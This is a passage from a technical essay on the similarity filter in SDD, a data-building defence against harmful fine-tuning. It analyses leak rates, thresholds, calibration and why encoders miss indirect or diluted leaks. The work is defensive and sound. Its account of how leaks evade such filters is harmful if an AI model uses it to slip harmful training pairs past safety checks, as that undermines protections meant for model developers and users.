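Here $t$ is the threshold and $m$ is the maximum number of tries. Chen and colleagues don't mention a limit, but without one the loop would never end if every answer in the pool scored above $t$ for an instruction.

The wording also leaves some doubt about whether a replacement answer is checked again, though "ensure its lack of relevance" suggests that it is. Skipping the second check would probably let few leaks through. If the filter rejected 5% of the first 8,000 answers and one random match in 1,000 were a leak, the 400 replacements would contain 0.4 leaks on average. Still, a second check requires only one more embedding per replacement, so there is little reason to skip it.

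### Why a rare leak still justifies a check

If each random match has a probability $b$ of being a leak, a set of $n$ pairs contains $nb$ leaks on average, and the probability of at least one is $1-(1-b)^n$. Nobody has published a base rate for SDD's data or for any similar set, so the rates used here are assumptions. At 1 in 1,000, SDD's 8,000 pairs would contain eight leaks on average, and the chance of having none would be about one in 3,000. At 1 in 100,000, the expected number would be 0.08, and the chance of at least one leak would be about 8%. Chen and colleagues' phrase "low probability" could describe either rate, so it is too vague to show whether the data is likely to contain a leak.

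A builder could try to measure the base rate by reading a random sample of pairs. If a sample of $k$ pairs contains no leak, the true rate is probably below $3/k$, at the 95% confidence level. It is therefore feasible to rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 pairs, but ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000, many times the size of the data set.

Sampling by score is more efficient. *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (2022) describes a similar search for rare pairs of sentences that report the same scientific finding. For a pilot study, the researchers drew pairs from 20 bands of cosine similarity, each 0.05 wide, and had annotators judge them. Bands below 0.65 contained very few matches, and matches became common only above 0.8, where there were few pairs overall. A builder looking for leaks could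 likewise read a fixed number of pairs from each band and weight the results by how many pairs the band contains. The low bands are still worth checking, since one match in the pilot scored only 0.41.

An average rate can also hide large differences between categories. Suppose 1 in 100 random answers gives real help with a request about "controversial topics, politics", but only 1 in 100,000 does so in SDD's other 13 categories. The political pairs, which number about 570, would then contain 5.7 leaks on average, and the other pairs would contain 0.07 in total. Six leaks in one category are probably worse than six spread over the whole data set, because they all train the model to comply with the same kind of request.

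At this scale, the filter needs only seconds or minutes of computing time, so even an 8% chance of a single leak may justify running it. Losing the answers it rejects is a more serious drawback.

### The expected number of draws

Let $r$ be the share of the answer pool that the filter rejects for a given instruction. The builder always draws once, and with probability $r$ has to start again from the same position. The expected number of draws $E$ therefore satisfies $E = 1 + rE$, which gives

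$$E = \frac{1}{1-r}.$$

Summing over the possible numbers of draws gives the same result. The builder needs exactly $k$ draws with probability $r^{k-1}(1-r)$, so the expected number of draws is the sum of $k\,r^{k-1}(1-r)$ over all $k$, which is $1/(1-r)$. The formula holds if the draws are independent and rejected answers go back into the pool.

With a limit of $m$ tries, the builder finds no acceptable answer with probability $r^m$. The table shows both quantities for several values of $r$, assuming $r$ is the same for every instruction.

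| Share of answers rejected | Expected draws per instruction, no limit | Expected draws for 8,000 pairs, no limit | Chance that 20 tries all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 8,081 | negligible |
| 10% | 1.11 | 8,889 | negligible |
| 50% | 2 | 16,000 | 1 in a million |
| 90% | 10 | 80,000 | 12% |
| 99% | 100 | 800,000 | 82% |

Redrawing therefore takes little computation unless the filter rejects nearly everything. However, $r$ will differ between instructions, and a few difficult ones can account for many of the draws. Suppose the filter rejects 1% of answers for 7,920 instructions and 99% for the other 80. The expected total is 16,000 draws, because the 80 difficult instructions need as many as all the others combined. Applying the average rejection rate of just under 2% to every instruction would give only about 8,160. With a limit of 20 tries per instruction, about 65 of the 80 difficult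 ones would end up without an answer.

A builder should therefore record the number of draws for each instruction, which takes no extra work and shows which instructions lead to repeated rejections. The overall rejection rate is not an estimate of the number of leaks. If 1 in 1,000 answers leaks harmful information and the filter rejects 5% of answers, at least 49 out of 50 rejected answers are harmless.

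### What to compare the answer with

SDD's filter compares the answer with the harmful instruction. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) gives some indication of what such a Sentence-BERT score measures. It compares prompts with the continuations that language models wrote for them, and finds that high scores often go with continuations that explain, expand or directly reinforce the prompt. It also compares texts with a single concept, carrots, and finds scores very close to 0 when the concept is absent. An answer that explains in similar words how to do what the instruction asks should therefore score high. A warning against doing it might also score high, while a useful answer that never mentions the subject could score close to 0. This comparison takes the least computation, since it needs only one embedding per instruction and one per answer drawn.

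The builder could instead compare the answer with a known harmful answer to the same instruction. Chen and colleagues would have had such answers, because they took their instructions from BeaverTails' harmful question-answer pairs. Suppose the instruction asks how to get into a neighbour's house while the family is away, and the known answer explains how to open the lock. A benign answer about a jammed lock has little in common with the instruction but a lot in common with the known answer. An encoder trained on paraphrases is also better suited to this comparison than to matching questions with answers, because both texts are answers.

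However, there is usually more than one way to carry out a harmful request. If the known answer recommends breaking a window, the advice about locks may pass. The known answer may also be too vague to serve as a reference. The comparison needs one extra embedding per instruction, and the builder has to keep a file of harmful answers. If an instruction comes without an answer, somebody would have to write or generate one.

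An analysis by Yao and colleagues points to a way of comparing the two answers through the model itself, without a sentence encoder. Let $y_h$ be the known harmful answer to instruction $x$, and $y$ the answer drawn from the pool. One small training step on $y$, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the loss on $y_h$ by approximately

$$\Delta L(x,y_h) \approx -\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(x,y)\cdot\nabla_\theta L(x,y_h).$$

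If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on $y$ lowers the loss on the harmful answer $y_h$, which makes the model more likely to give that answer. Yao and colleagues describe a useful random answer as one whose loss runs in the opposite direction from that of the harmful answer. They use this to explain why random answers can help a model unlearn, and do not propose it as a filter. A filter that compared gradients would come closer than any text comparison to measuring whether training on $y$ makes the harmful answer more likely, but it would require computing gradients through the full language model for every answer. The builder would also still have to choose a threshold, because fluent English of any kind might lower the loss on $y_h$ a little.

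A stricter filter would compare each answer with every harmful instruction in the data set and reject it if any score is too high. This catches answers that leak nothing in their current pair but would help with another instruction. The builder may not want such answers in the pool at all. The check can run once before matching, and then any remaining answer can go with any instruction without redraws. Even for 50,000 answers this is quick, because the encoder embeds each text only once.

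Each answer now has 8,000 chances of being rejected. If a harmless answer exceeded the threshold for one instruction in 10,000, and the comparisons were independent, it would pass all of them with probability $0.9999^{8000}$, or about 45%. At one instruction in 1,000, the probability would be 0.03%, which would leave about 17 of the 50,000 answers. The real losses would be smaller, because many harmful instructions resemble each other and tend to reject the same answers. But the threshold would still have to be considerably higher than for a comparison with one instruction, which would let more leaks through.

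Chen and colleagues could also compare the instruction with the answer's original question, but they would first have to restore the questions they discarded. They could combine several of these comparisons and reject any answer that fails at least one. Each comparison would then need its own threshold, because two answers may typically score higher than a question paired with an answer, and each one would add to the share of answers rejected.

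### How resampling changes the mix of answers

Before filtering, every answer in the pool is equally likely to appear in the training data. Afterwards, an answer appears less often the more harmful instructions it resembles. If the filter rejects a share $r$ of the pool for every instruction, and rejects a particular answer for a share $\rho$ of the instructions, that answer appears

$$\frac{1-\rho}{1-r}$$

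times as often as before. With $r$ at 5%, an answer that the filter never rejects becomes about 5% more common, while one that it rejects for half of the instructions becomes 47% less common. The overall mix changes little at such rates, but particular subjects can lose much of their share.

Those subjects are likely to be chemistry, medicine, computer security, law and politics, because they share vocabulary with harmful requests. Recipes and travel advice would take their place. This could be a disadvantage for SDD, which is supposed to work because an attacker damages the model's ability to write text like its original answers. If those answers rarely concern chemistry or computers, the attack may do less damage to the model's writing on the subjects the attacker cares about. No experiment has tested this. A concerned builder could draw each replacement from the same subject area as the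 rejected answer, which would preserve the mix of subjects but require more redraws and probably cause more leaks.

Resampling may also favour answers of a certain length. The embedding of a short answer about door locks mostly reflects door locks. The embedding of a long guide to home repairs averages the same advice with everything else, so the guide may score lower against an instruction about burglary. In that case the filter removes short answers and leaves long ones. A different encoder or pool could reverse the effect, since a longer text also has more opportunities to overlap with the instruction. Comparing the average length of accepted and rejected answers would show which lengths the filter favours.

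Broad instructions can also make the filter run out of tries. A request for ways to manipulate people, for example, is related to almost any advice about friendship, work or negotiation, so the filter may reject much of the pool. If the tries run out, the builder has to drop the instruction, accept the lowest-scoring answer or raise the threshold for it. Dropping the instruction is safe for that pair, but if broad instructions are concentrated in a few categories, SDD's 14 categories will no longer be evenly split.

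Redrawing cannot help with some broad instructions. If someone asks for text to fill a spam website, nearly every well-written answer in the pool will do, whatever its subject. The filter would accept an answer about gardening because it has nothing in common with the request. Such an instruction has a base rate close to 100%, so it does not belong in a data set built by random matching.

### Missing details in SDD

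Chen and colleagues link to their code, but the paper itself gives too little information to repeat the selection step. It omits the checkpoint, the threshold, how many answers the filter rejected, how many redraws followed and whether they were limited. It also mentions no manual review of the accepted or rejected pairs. One section names Alpaca as a source of answers and another names "ALPACA-Llama", without explaining whether they are the same, and neither gives the proportion of answers that came from LIMA.

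Other papers report such details in a sentence or two, even for routine data cleaning. *PROMPT2BOX* (2026) removes near-duplicate instructions using the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 and a threshold of 0.9. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.85 to find repeated steps in a model's reasoning, and explains the choice. The researchers read 100 reasoning traces per data set and ranked the models by how repetitive the traces seemed. They then compared this ranking with those produced by 21 evenly spaced thresholds from 0 to 1. Neither paper's threshold would suit SDD's filter, because both are meant for texts that say nearly the same thing, and an answer can help with an instruction without repeating it.

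The missing details also affect attempts to reproduce SDD. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) re-implemented it and six other defences in *TamperBench*, a toolkit for testing how well models withstand tampering. They raised the learning rate from $5 \times 10^{-7}$ to $2 \times 10^{-5}$ because the published value had little defensive effect, but they describe no similarity filter. If their training pairs do contain leaks, the learning rate, now 40 times higher, would give each leak more influence on the model than the original rate would.

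## Choosing the similarity threshold

Chen and colleagues replace an answer when its similarity to the harmful instruction "exceeds a threshold". A lower threshold makes the filter stricter, so it leaves fewer leaks in the data (missed leaks) but replaces more harmless answers (needless rejections). Raising the threshold has the opposite effect.

### Overlapping scores

Some harmless answers are likely to score higher than some leaks, in which case no threshold can separate the two groups without errors. For the request about a charity scam, a harmless newspaper article about victims of fraud might score 0.6 and the letter to donors only 0.3, so any threshold that rejects the letter also rejects the article.

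*Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) states this problem in general form for semantic caches, which store a language model's answers and reuse one when a new question is similar enough to an old one. In a cache, a high score means that the system accepts the stored answer, whereas a high score in the leak filter means rejection. The logic is the same in both directions. For an instruction $x$, a leak $y_L$ and a harmless answer $y_H$, if

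$$\cos(x, y_H) \geq \cos(x, y_L),$$

then every threshold that rejects $y_L$ also rejects $y_H$. Neither a better number nor a rescaled score can separate the two. That takes a different encoder or an additional check.

Nobody has published score distributions for leaks, but in related tasks the scores of correct and incorrect matches overlap substantially. *Similarity Is Not Validity* notes this overlap in cache matching, where an added condition can change the right answer to a question while barely moving its embedding. In *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026), paraphrases of the same short factual statement consistently scored above 0.95 with the encoder E5-base, but so did some statements with different meanings. The researchers kept the 0.95 threshold and added fixed rules that compare negations, numbers and certain relations.

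Both tasks involve finding near-perfect matches between texts of the same kind. A leak filter compares an instruction with an answer written for another purpose, so the scores of matching and non-matching pairs probably overlap more.

### How many leaks remain

Three quantities determine how many leaks stay in the data. Let $p$ be the base rate, $t$ the share of leaks that the filter catches, and $f$ the share of harmless answers that it rejects. (In the procedure above, $t$ stood for the threshold itself.) A random draw is a leak that passes the filter with probability $p(1-t)$, and a harmless answer that passes with probability $(1-p)(1-f)$. Every stored answer belongs to one of these groups, including the replacements, since each of them is a new random draw that has passed the same check. The share of leaks in the finished data is therefore

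$$\frac{p(1-t)}{p(1-t) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

The denominator is the share of all draws that the filter accepts, so it also determines how many extra draws are needed. The table applies the formula to 8,000 pairs with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, or eight leaks on average without a filter. The values of $t$ and $f$ are illustrative, because nobody has measured either for a leak filter.

| Setting | Leaks caught ($t$) | Harmless answers rejected ($f$) | Expected leaks left | Chance of at least one leak | Extra draws |
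|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50% | 0.5% | 4.0 | 98% | 44 |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 0.84 | 57% | about 430 |
| Strict | 99% | 30% | 0.11 | 11% | about 3,440 |

Even the strict setting leaves roughly a one in nine chance that the data contains a leak. The expected number of leaks is slightly higher than the 0.08 that would come from missing 1% of eight leaks, because the filter also rejects 30% of harmless answers and each replacement could be a leak.

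For a small base rate, the formula is close to $p(1-t)/(1-f)$. A high rejection rate is not evidence that a filter works, because a filter that rejected answers at random would have $t = f$, and the share of leaks would stay at $p$ however many answers it rejected.

The results for the three settings are roughly what we would expect if both groups of scores followed bell curves of equal width, with averages about 2.8 standard deviations apart. If an encoder placed the averages only half as far apart, the filter would have to reject far more harmless answers, about 45% to catch 90% of leaks and about 82% to catch 99%. Catching 99% would require some 37,000 extra draws and still leave 0.45 leaks on average, four times as many as the strict setting in the table.

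### Why a strict threshold costs little

Each needless rejection requires one more draw, as long as the pool has plenty of other suitable answers. Moving from the lenient to the middle setting takes about 120 extra draws for each leak prevented, and moving from the middle to the strict setting takes about 4,100. An encoder can process even 4,100 short answers in seconds.

The builder can turn this comparison into a rule. Let $K$ be the number of needless rejections that the builder would accept to avoid one missed leak. It is then worth rejecting an answer with score $s$ if

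$$K \cdot \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{P(s \mid \text{leak})}{P(s \mid \text{harmless})} > 1.$$

The last fraction measures how much more common the score is among leaks than among harmless answers. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and $K$ at 1,000, the first two factors roughly cancel, so the filter should reject any score that is more common among leaks. With $K$ at 10,000, it should reject even a score that is nine times as common among harmless answers. Since a leak trains the model to comply with a harmful request and a redraw takes a fraction of a second, a high $K$ seems reasonable.

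This argument depends on having a large pool. With 50,000 answers, the strict setting still leaves 35,000 for each instruction. With 500 answers, each one already appears 16 times on average in a set of 8,000 pairs. If the instructions are similar and the filter rejects the same 30% of answers for all of them, the remaining 350 appear about 23 times each, and the model may start to memorise them. A stricter threshold also increases the two side effects of resampling described earlier. It shifts the data further away from subjects such as chemistry and law, and it makes more broad instructions run out of tries.

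Beyond a certain point, a stricter threshold can leave more leaks in the data. Suppose the last 1% of leaks, like the letter to donors, have no surface similarity to their instructions and so score as low as any harmless answer. Lowering the threshold until the filter rejects 60% of harmless answers instead of 30% might catch none of these leaks. The expected number of leaks would then rise from 0.11 to 0.20, because the filter would replace more harmless answers with new draws, some of which would also be undetectable leaks.

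### A fixed number

The simplest approach is to use one threshold for every pair. Encoders score on different scales, so a threshold can suit only one of them. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) found that a threshold of 0.8 accepted between 17.5% and 84.5% of the same sentence pairs, depending on which of six encoders scored them.

Developers of semantic caches often choose a threshold by trial. *GPT Semantic Cache* (2024) reports testing thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9 in steps of 0.05 and settling on 0.8, where more than 97% of reused answers were right. *MeanCache* (2024) found that one encoder worked best at 0.78 rather than at 0.7, the value suggested by an existing cache called GPTCache. These thresholds are for comparing questions with each other, so none of them is a sensible default for comparing an instruction with an answer.

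Even with a single encoder, one threshold may not suit every subject. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) studied test questions that reappear reworded in training data and inflate a model's test results. They found that abstract algebra questions resemble each other much more than sociology questions do. A threshold of 0.8 works for algebra but misses reworded sociology questions, while a threshold of 0.4 flags many algebra questions that are merely on the same subject.

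Yang and colleagues then tested detection on 100 reworded pairs and 100 random pairs per subject, with the threshold fixed at 0.5. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged pairs that are reworded with the share of reworded pairs that the method finds. An encoder trained on questions and answers scored 0.985 on reworded questions in algebra and sociology, but only 0.805 in US history. A multilingual encoder fell from 0.985 in sociology to 0.111 in history, which means it found at most 11 of the 100 reworded questions. The 0.111 is hard to explain, since the same encoder scored 0.985 on Chinese translations of the history questions, but the first encoder's smaller drop also suggests that one threshold does not suit every subject. For programming problems, they used a threshold of 0.6 for one encoder and 0.9 for another.

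SDD's 14 categories of harmful instructions probably differ in a similar way. If requests about weapons share little vocabulary with ordinary answers and requests about politics share a lot, a single threshold will be lenient for weapons and strict for politics. A builder who uses fixed thresholds should at least consider setting one per category.

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) also found no universally accepted threshold for high similarity when they measured near-duplicates in AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests. They therefore tried values from 0.7 to 0.99 and ran the same test on equally large samples from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The share of AdvBench's 520 requests with a near-duplicate fell from about 89% at a threshold of 0.85 to just over 45% at 0.95 and just over 11% at 0.99.

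The analysis is still informative because it compares the safety datasets with GSM8K. At a threshold of 0.85, only about 6% of the math problems in the AdvBench-sized GSM8K sample had a near-duplicate. In HarmBench, 16% of entries had one, against 3.5% in its own GSM8K sample. Golchin and Wetter could therefore conclude that both safety datasets contain unusually many near-duplicates without deciding which threshold was right. A filter does need a specific threshold, because it has to accept or reject each answer, but its builder can still report the rejection rate at many thresholds to show readers how much the rate depends on the choice.

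### A percentile

The builder can fix the share of answers to reject instead of fixing the score. The threshold is then the score that cuts off, say, the top 5% of the pool, so it adjusts to the encoder's scale. Suppose the similarity scores of random instruction-answer pairs followed a bell curve, with the same average and spread that Kim and colleagues measured for random pairs of prompts. Rejecting the top 5% would then require a threshold of about 0.27 with SBERT-all and about 0.79 with Sentence-T5-Base.

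The closest published example is Self-Contrast, a method for training a model to prefer good answers to poor ones (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2024, *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment*). It starts with prompts that already have a good answer and has the model write 32 more answers to each prompt, to use as the poor ones. Some of these are actually good and shouldn't be trained against, so a filter embeds all the answers and removes those with the highest cosine similarity to the known good answer. The researchers kept the least similar 25% (eight of the 32) on two general data sets and the least similar 75% on a safety data set.

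Liu, Song and colleagues also tested how strict this filter should be. They used a separate model that scores answer quality to check whether each supposedly poor answer really was worse than the good one. This was true more often as the filter became stricter, down to keeping one answer in 16. But when the filter was too strict, the trained model scored lower on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability. They explain that the least similar answers are often off-topic or too easy to tell from good ones, so the model learns little from them.

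This explanation does not apply to SDD, where off-topic answers are the goal. The result is still a reason not to judge a threshold only by how clean the data looks, since cleaner data produced a worse model here. The large difference between 25% and 75% also suggests that no percentile is right in every case.

For SDD, the builder could draw 20 answers for each instruction, discard the highest-scoring one and pick one of the other 19 at random. This rejects exactly 5% of the draws for every instruction and never runs out of tries. Picking the lowest-scoring answer would be much stricter, but it would fill the data with the texts least like harmful requests.

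A percentile threshold has the opposite weakness to a fixed one. It rejects the same share of answers whether an instruction has many potential leaks or none. If 10% of the answers in the pool would help with a broad request, a filter that rejects the most similar 5% misses at least half of them, so at least about 5.3% of the remaining answers are leaks. If no answer in the pool could help with a narrow request, every rejection is needless, though this does little harm.

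There is some evidence that percentile thresholds discard fewer good candidates than fixed thresholds. *LLM-Assisted Discovery of Typed Semantic Links for Ontology Network Construction* (2026) describes a search for related concepts in structured vocabularies, which grouped the concepts into clusters and kept pairs scoring above the 90th percentile within each cluster. A fixed threshold of 0.97 produced 30% fewer pairs without measurably increasing the share that were correct.

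The builder can also take the percentile from the scores of known non-matches. *Semantic Entanglement in Vector-Based Retrieval* (2026) sets one of its thresholds at the 90th percentile of scores between passages known to be about different topics. For a leak filter, the non-matches would be pairs that somebody has checked and found harmless. A threshold at the 95th percentile of their scores would fix $f$ at about 5%. Because leaks are so rare, even an unchecked sample of random pairs would give nearly the same threshold. The builder can't estimate $t$, the share of leaks caught, from any of these percentiles.

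### A labelled calibration set

To estimate $t$, the builder needs pairs that are known to be leaks. Suppose the builder collects $n$ of them and places the threshold just below the lowest score among them. If a new leak comes from the same source as the collected ones, and no two scores are equal, each of the $n+1$ leaks is equally likely to have the lowest score. The filter therefore misses the new leak with probability

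$$\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

With 29 known leaks this is about 3.3%, and with 99 it is 1%. If 1 in 1,000 random pairs is a leak, finding 99 would require reading about 99,000 pairs, so the builder would have to produce most of the leaks deliberately.

BeaverTails already supplies harmful answers to SDD's instructions, but these are poor test cases for accidental leaks. They respond directly to an instruction, so they tend to repeat its subject and vocabulary. A filter might catch nearly all of them and still miss the lock advice or the letter to donors. For more realistic test cases, people could search the pool for ordinary answers that help with one of the instructions and pair the two. This would take more effort, and the searchers may miss the same indirect leaks as the encoder.

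With both leaks and harmless pairs in the calibration set, the builder can estimate how the probability of a leak rises with the score. A common choice is the S-shaped curve

$$P(\text{leak} \mid s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha s+\beta)}},$$

where the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the curve to the labelled pairs. If a builder would accept $K$ needless rejections to avoid one missed leak, the threshold is the score at which the odds of a leak equal $1/K$:

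$$s^* = \frac{-\ln K-\beta}{\alpha}.$$

The set will contain far more leaks than random matching produces, so the builder must first adjust $\beta$ to the real base rate. The builder has to guess this rate because it is unknown, so the resulting probabilities can be no more accurate than that guess.

Tacheny fitted curves of this kind to 5,749 rated sentence pairs to convert each encoder's scores into human similarity ratings. At a threshold of 0.8, the share of accepted pairs that people considered similar ranged from 29.0% to 73.4% across the six encoders before calibration, and from 78.9% to 85.9% after. On two data sets rated under other instructions, the calibrated scores no longer matched the ratings, although the encoders still agreed with each other. Calibrating on similarity ratings is therefore not enough for a leak filter, which needs judgements of whether an answer helps. Like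 any rescaling, calibration also leaves the overlap unchanged.

Many researchers choose the threshold with the best F1 score on labelled data, as *Semantic Entanglement in Vector-Based Retrieval* does with documents labelled by at least two people. F1 is a poor guide when leaks are rare. In the test by Yang and colleagues, where half of the pairs were positive, a score of 0.985 could mean that the method found all 100 reworded pairs and wrongly flagged three of the 100 random ones. A leak filter with the same error rates would catch all eight leaks among 8,000 random matches but also reject about 240 harmless answers. Its F1 score would be 0.06, even though it would be an excellent filter for SDD's purposes. A builder who maximised F1 on realistic data would choose a much more lenient threshold and miss leaks in order to keep harmless answers that are easy to replace.

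The labels can also be wrong, especially if they come from a language model. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a cache called vCache, which sets its thresholds by checking whether a stored answer agrees with the language model's current answer. Its guarantee therefore limits how often reused answers disagree with the model, not how often they are wrong. In the tests, 62% to 92% of the reused answers were wrong, in line with the model's accuracy. A leak filter calibrated on an LLM judge's labels would likewise reproduce the judge's errors.

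An independent check can sometimes replace labels. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026) looks for functions that developers could reuse on other hardware, and checks each candidate pair against four conditions. It tries 200 thresholds and selects the highest one that keeps every pair meeting all four. The builder of a leak filter could do the same with pairs that a judge has flagged as leaks. However, a judge reliable enough for this could also check the accepted answers directly.

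### A threshold for each instruction

If subjects need different thresholds, individual instructions may as well. *Adaptive Semantic Prompt Caching with VectorQ* (2025), an early version of the work on vCache, argues that a single threshold is insufficient and learns a separate one for each stored prompt. In the re-implementation described in *Many Steps into One*, the cache fits an S-shaped curve for each stored prompt that relates similarity to the chance that the stored answer is right, then adds a safety margin for uncertainty. Without the margin, the cache reused answers for about 85% of queries, but between 1% and 5.36% of all queries received an outdated answer.

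A cache can learn such thresholds because users repeatedly ask similar questions, and each time the system can check whether the stored answer was right. But SDD uses each harmful instruction only once. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a reviewer would have to read about 1,000 answers to find a single leak for one instruction, or about eight million answers for the whole data set. Learning a threshold for each instruction from labelled answers is therefore impractical.

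The percentile method avoids this problem by setting a threshold for each instruction from unlabelled scores. A builder could combine it with labels for each of the 14 categories, for example by collecting 29 known leaks in each and choosing the percentile that would have caught them all. Collecting these 406 leaks would be considerable but feasible work. The labels would also reveal any categories where similarity is the wrong tool because catching the known leaks means rejecting most of the pool.

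### Checking the accepted pairs

Whichever method the builder uses, reading a sample of the accepted pairs can easily miss rare leaks. If a reviewer reads 300 pairs and finds no leak, the true rate could still be about 1%, by the rule of three (three divided by the sample size). In a data set of 8,000 pairs, that would be 80 leaks, ten times the eight that random matching would produce without any filter at the assumed base rate. If the data set had only eight leaks, a sample of 300 would contain none of them about 74% of the time.

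Larger samples help only slowly. If the data contains $L$ leaks and a reviewer reads $k$ of the 8,000 pairs at random, the chance of finding none is approximately

$$\left(1-\frac{k}{8000}\right)^L.$$

The reviewer has to read about 2,500 pairs without finding a leak to rule out eight or more leaks with 95% confidence. Anything less is not good evidence that the filter has improved on the assumed base rate. Ruling out even a single leak with the same confidence requires reading 7,600 of the 8,000 pairs without finding one. At half a minute per pair, one person could read all 8,000 in about 67 hours, so a complete review is a realistic alternative to sampling for a data set of this size.

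Testing the filter on known leaks needs fewer pairs, because every pair is informative. If the filter catches 29 out of 29 leaks, the builder can be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of leaks of that kind. To support a claim of 99% with the same confidence, it would have to catch 299 out of 299. The test leaks must not have been used to choose the threshold, since a threshold set below the lowest calibration score automatically catches every leak in the calibration set.

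The share of harmless answers rejected is much easier to measure. Among 1,000 random pairs, a filter that rejects 5% of harmless answers will reject about 50, and the estimate will usually be within 1.4 percentage points of the true value. A builder can therefore estimate quite precisely how many harmless answers a threshold rejects, but only roughly how many leaks it lets through.

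## Leaks the score misses and harmless answers it rejects

A similarity threshold sorts answers by relevance rather than by whether they help with the instruction. The table shows relevance and helpfulness separately for a request about getting into a neighbour's house while the family is on holiday.

| | Helps with the break-in | Does not help with it |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly relevant | A locksmith's guide to opening a door without its key (correct rejection) | Advice on choosing a burglar alarm (needless rejection) |
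| Not obviously relevant | A courier's tips for telling whether anyone is at home (missed leak) | A recipe for bread (correct acceptance) |

A general text on how locks work is harder to classify. It might explain why only the right key turns a lock, which any encyclopaedia covers and which hardly helps a burglar open one. Most reviewers would probably put it in the same cell as the advice on alarms. If the text moved gradually from principle to practice, it would become a leak at some point, but its subject and vocabulary would barely change, so an encoder would probably give it much the same score before and after. Reviewers therefore need a written rule for how much help makes a text a leak before they label any pairs. Under a stricter rule, more of the pool counts as leaks, so the base rate rises.

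### Answers that share little wording with the request

Shared wording raises encoders' similarity scores, even though encoders ought to recognise the same meaning in different words. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, measured this in retrievers, which are models built for search. They turned facts from Wikipedia into questions and built pairs of documents that differ in a single respect. In one test, both documents contain the answer, but only one uses the same form of a name as the question, such as "US" rather than "United States". Their published t-statistics, from 250 questions, imply that the matching form raised the score by about 0.9 standard deviations of the paired differences in one version of the retriever Contriever, and about 1.05 in Dragon+.

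Containing the answer affected a document's score less reliably. A version of Contriever trained without labelled questions tended to give higher scores to documents that named the right person or place but left out the answer. With such an encoder, a newspaper report that keeps repeating "the neighbour's house" could outscore a trade manual that explains door hardware in technical terms.

In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) found a similar dependence on wording in nine encoder configurations, using 80 sentence pairs in which agreement in meaning and overlap in wording vary independently. Even among pairs in the same overlap group, the cosine tended to rise with the share of words in common. The threshold that best separated agreement from disagreement also differed by 0.11 to 0.56 between pairs with much shared wording and pairs with little. A threshold that suits answers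 in the request's own words is therefore probably too high for technical ones. The evidence is thin, with only ten pairs per combination and one annotator, but it agrees with the results for retrievers.

### One useful passage in a long answer

Text beyond an encoder's input limit has no effect on the score at all. Within the limit, a useful passage still counts for less the more unrelated text surrounds it. An idealised case shows by how much. Suppose an answer has ten segments whose embeddings $s_1, \ldots, s_{10}$ all have length one and are at right angles to each other. One segment has a cosine of 0.8 with the instruction $q$, and the other nine have a cosine of 0. If the embedding of the whole answer is the average of the ten, its dot product with $q$ is $0.8/10 = 0.08$ and its length is $\sqrt{10}/10 \approx 0.316$, so

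$$\cos(q, \bar{s}) = \frac{0.08}{0.316} \approx 0.25.$$

In general, an answer with one relevant segment of score $s$ among $k$ segments has an overall score of $s/\sqrt{k}$. The 5% threshold estimated earlier for SBERT-all was about 0.27, so the filter would reject the useful segment alone but accept the longer answer that contains it.

The dilution is worse if the other segments resemble each other, as they would in a guide on one subject. If every pair of the nine unrelated segments has a cosine of 0.3, the score of the whole answer falls to 0.14. These figures are only rough estimates, because real encoders do not average finished segments, and each token's vector already depends on the rest of the text.

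Measurements on retrievers show an effect in the same direction. Fayyaz and colleagues found that retrievers consistently scored a single sentence that answers the question higher than the same sentence followed by the rest of its article. They attribute this to a "pollution effect", in which unrelated content reduces how much the embedding reflects the useful sentence.

Scores also dropped in every retriever when Fayyaz and colleagues moved the useful sentence from the beginning of a document to later places and kept everything else the same. A version of Contriever that averages its token vectors was among the worst affected. Averaging gives every token the same weight, but the vectors still carry information about position. Fayyaz and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the preference for openings arises during contrastive pre-training and grows with further training on search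 queries.

In their hardest test, one document has the answering sentence in the middle, with four unrelated sentences before it and the same four after it. The competing document repeats the name from the question but doesn't contain the answer. A random choice would pick the document with the answer half the time, but the eight models tested picked it in only 0.4% to 8.0% of cases. The competing documents were deliberately misleading, and Sentence-BERT was not among the models, so the test can't be used to estimate how many leaks SDD's filter misses. But the result makes it doubtful that the filter would detect a few sentences about opening a stuck door halfway through a long guide to home repairs.

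A builder can avoid dilution by scoring each segment separately and rejecting the answer if any segment exceeds the threshold. In the idealised case this recovers the full 0.8. It also gives harmless answers more chances to fail. If the filter rejects 5% of harmless segments and its errors are independent, it rejects

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

of harmless answers with ten segments. The builder can compensate with a higher threshold for longer answers. The table gives the segment-level rejection rate that keeps the total at 5%, and the threshold this would require if segments scored like the random pairs of prompts in SBERT-all and followed a bell curve.

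| Segments in the answer | Harmless answers rejected at 5% per segment | Rate per segment for 5% in total | Threshold for that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 0.27 |
| 5 | 23% | 1.0% | 0.34 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.51% | 0.37 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.26% | 0.40 |

Even the highest of these thresholds is far below 0.8, so the correction causes few missed leaks when one segment clearly resembles the request. It causes more when the leaking segments score around 0.35. The errors won't be independent, because segments of one answer usually share a subject. The true rejection rate for ten segments at 5% each is therefore probably between 5% and 40%.

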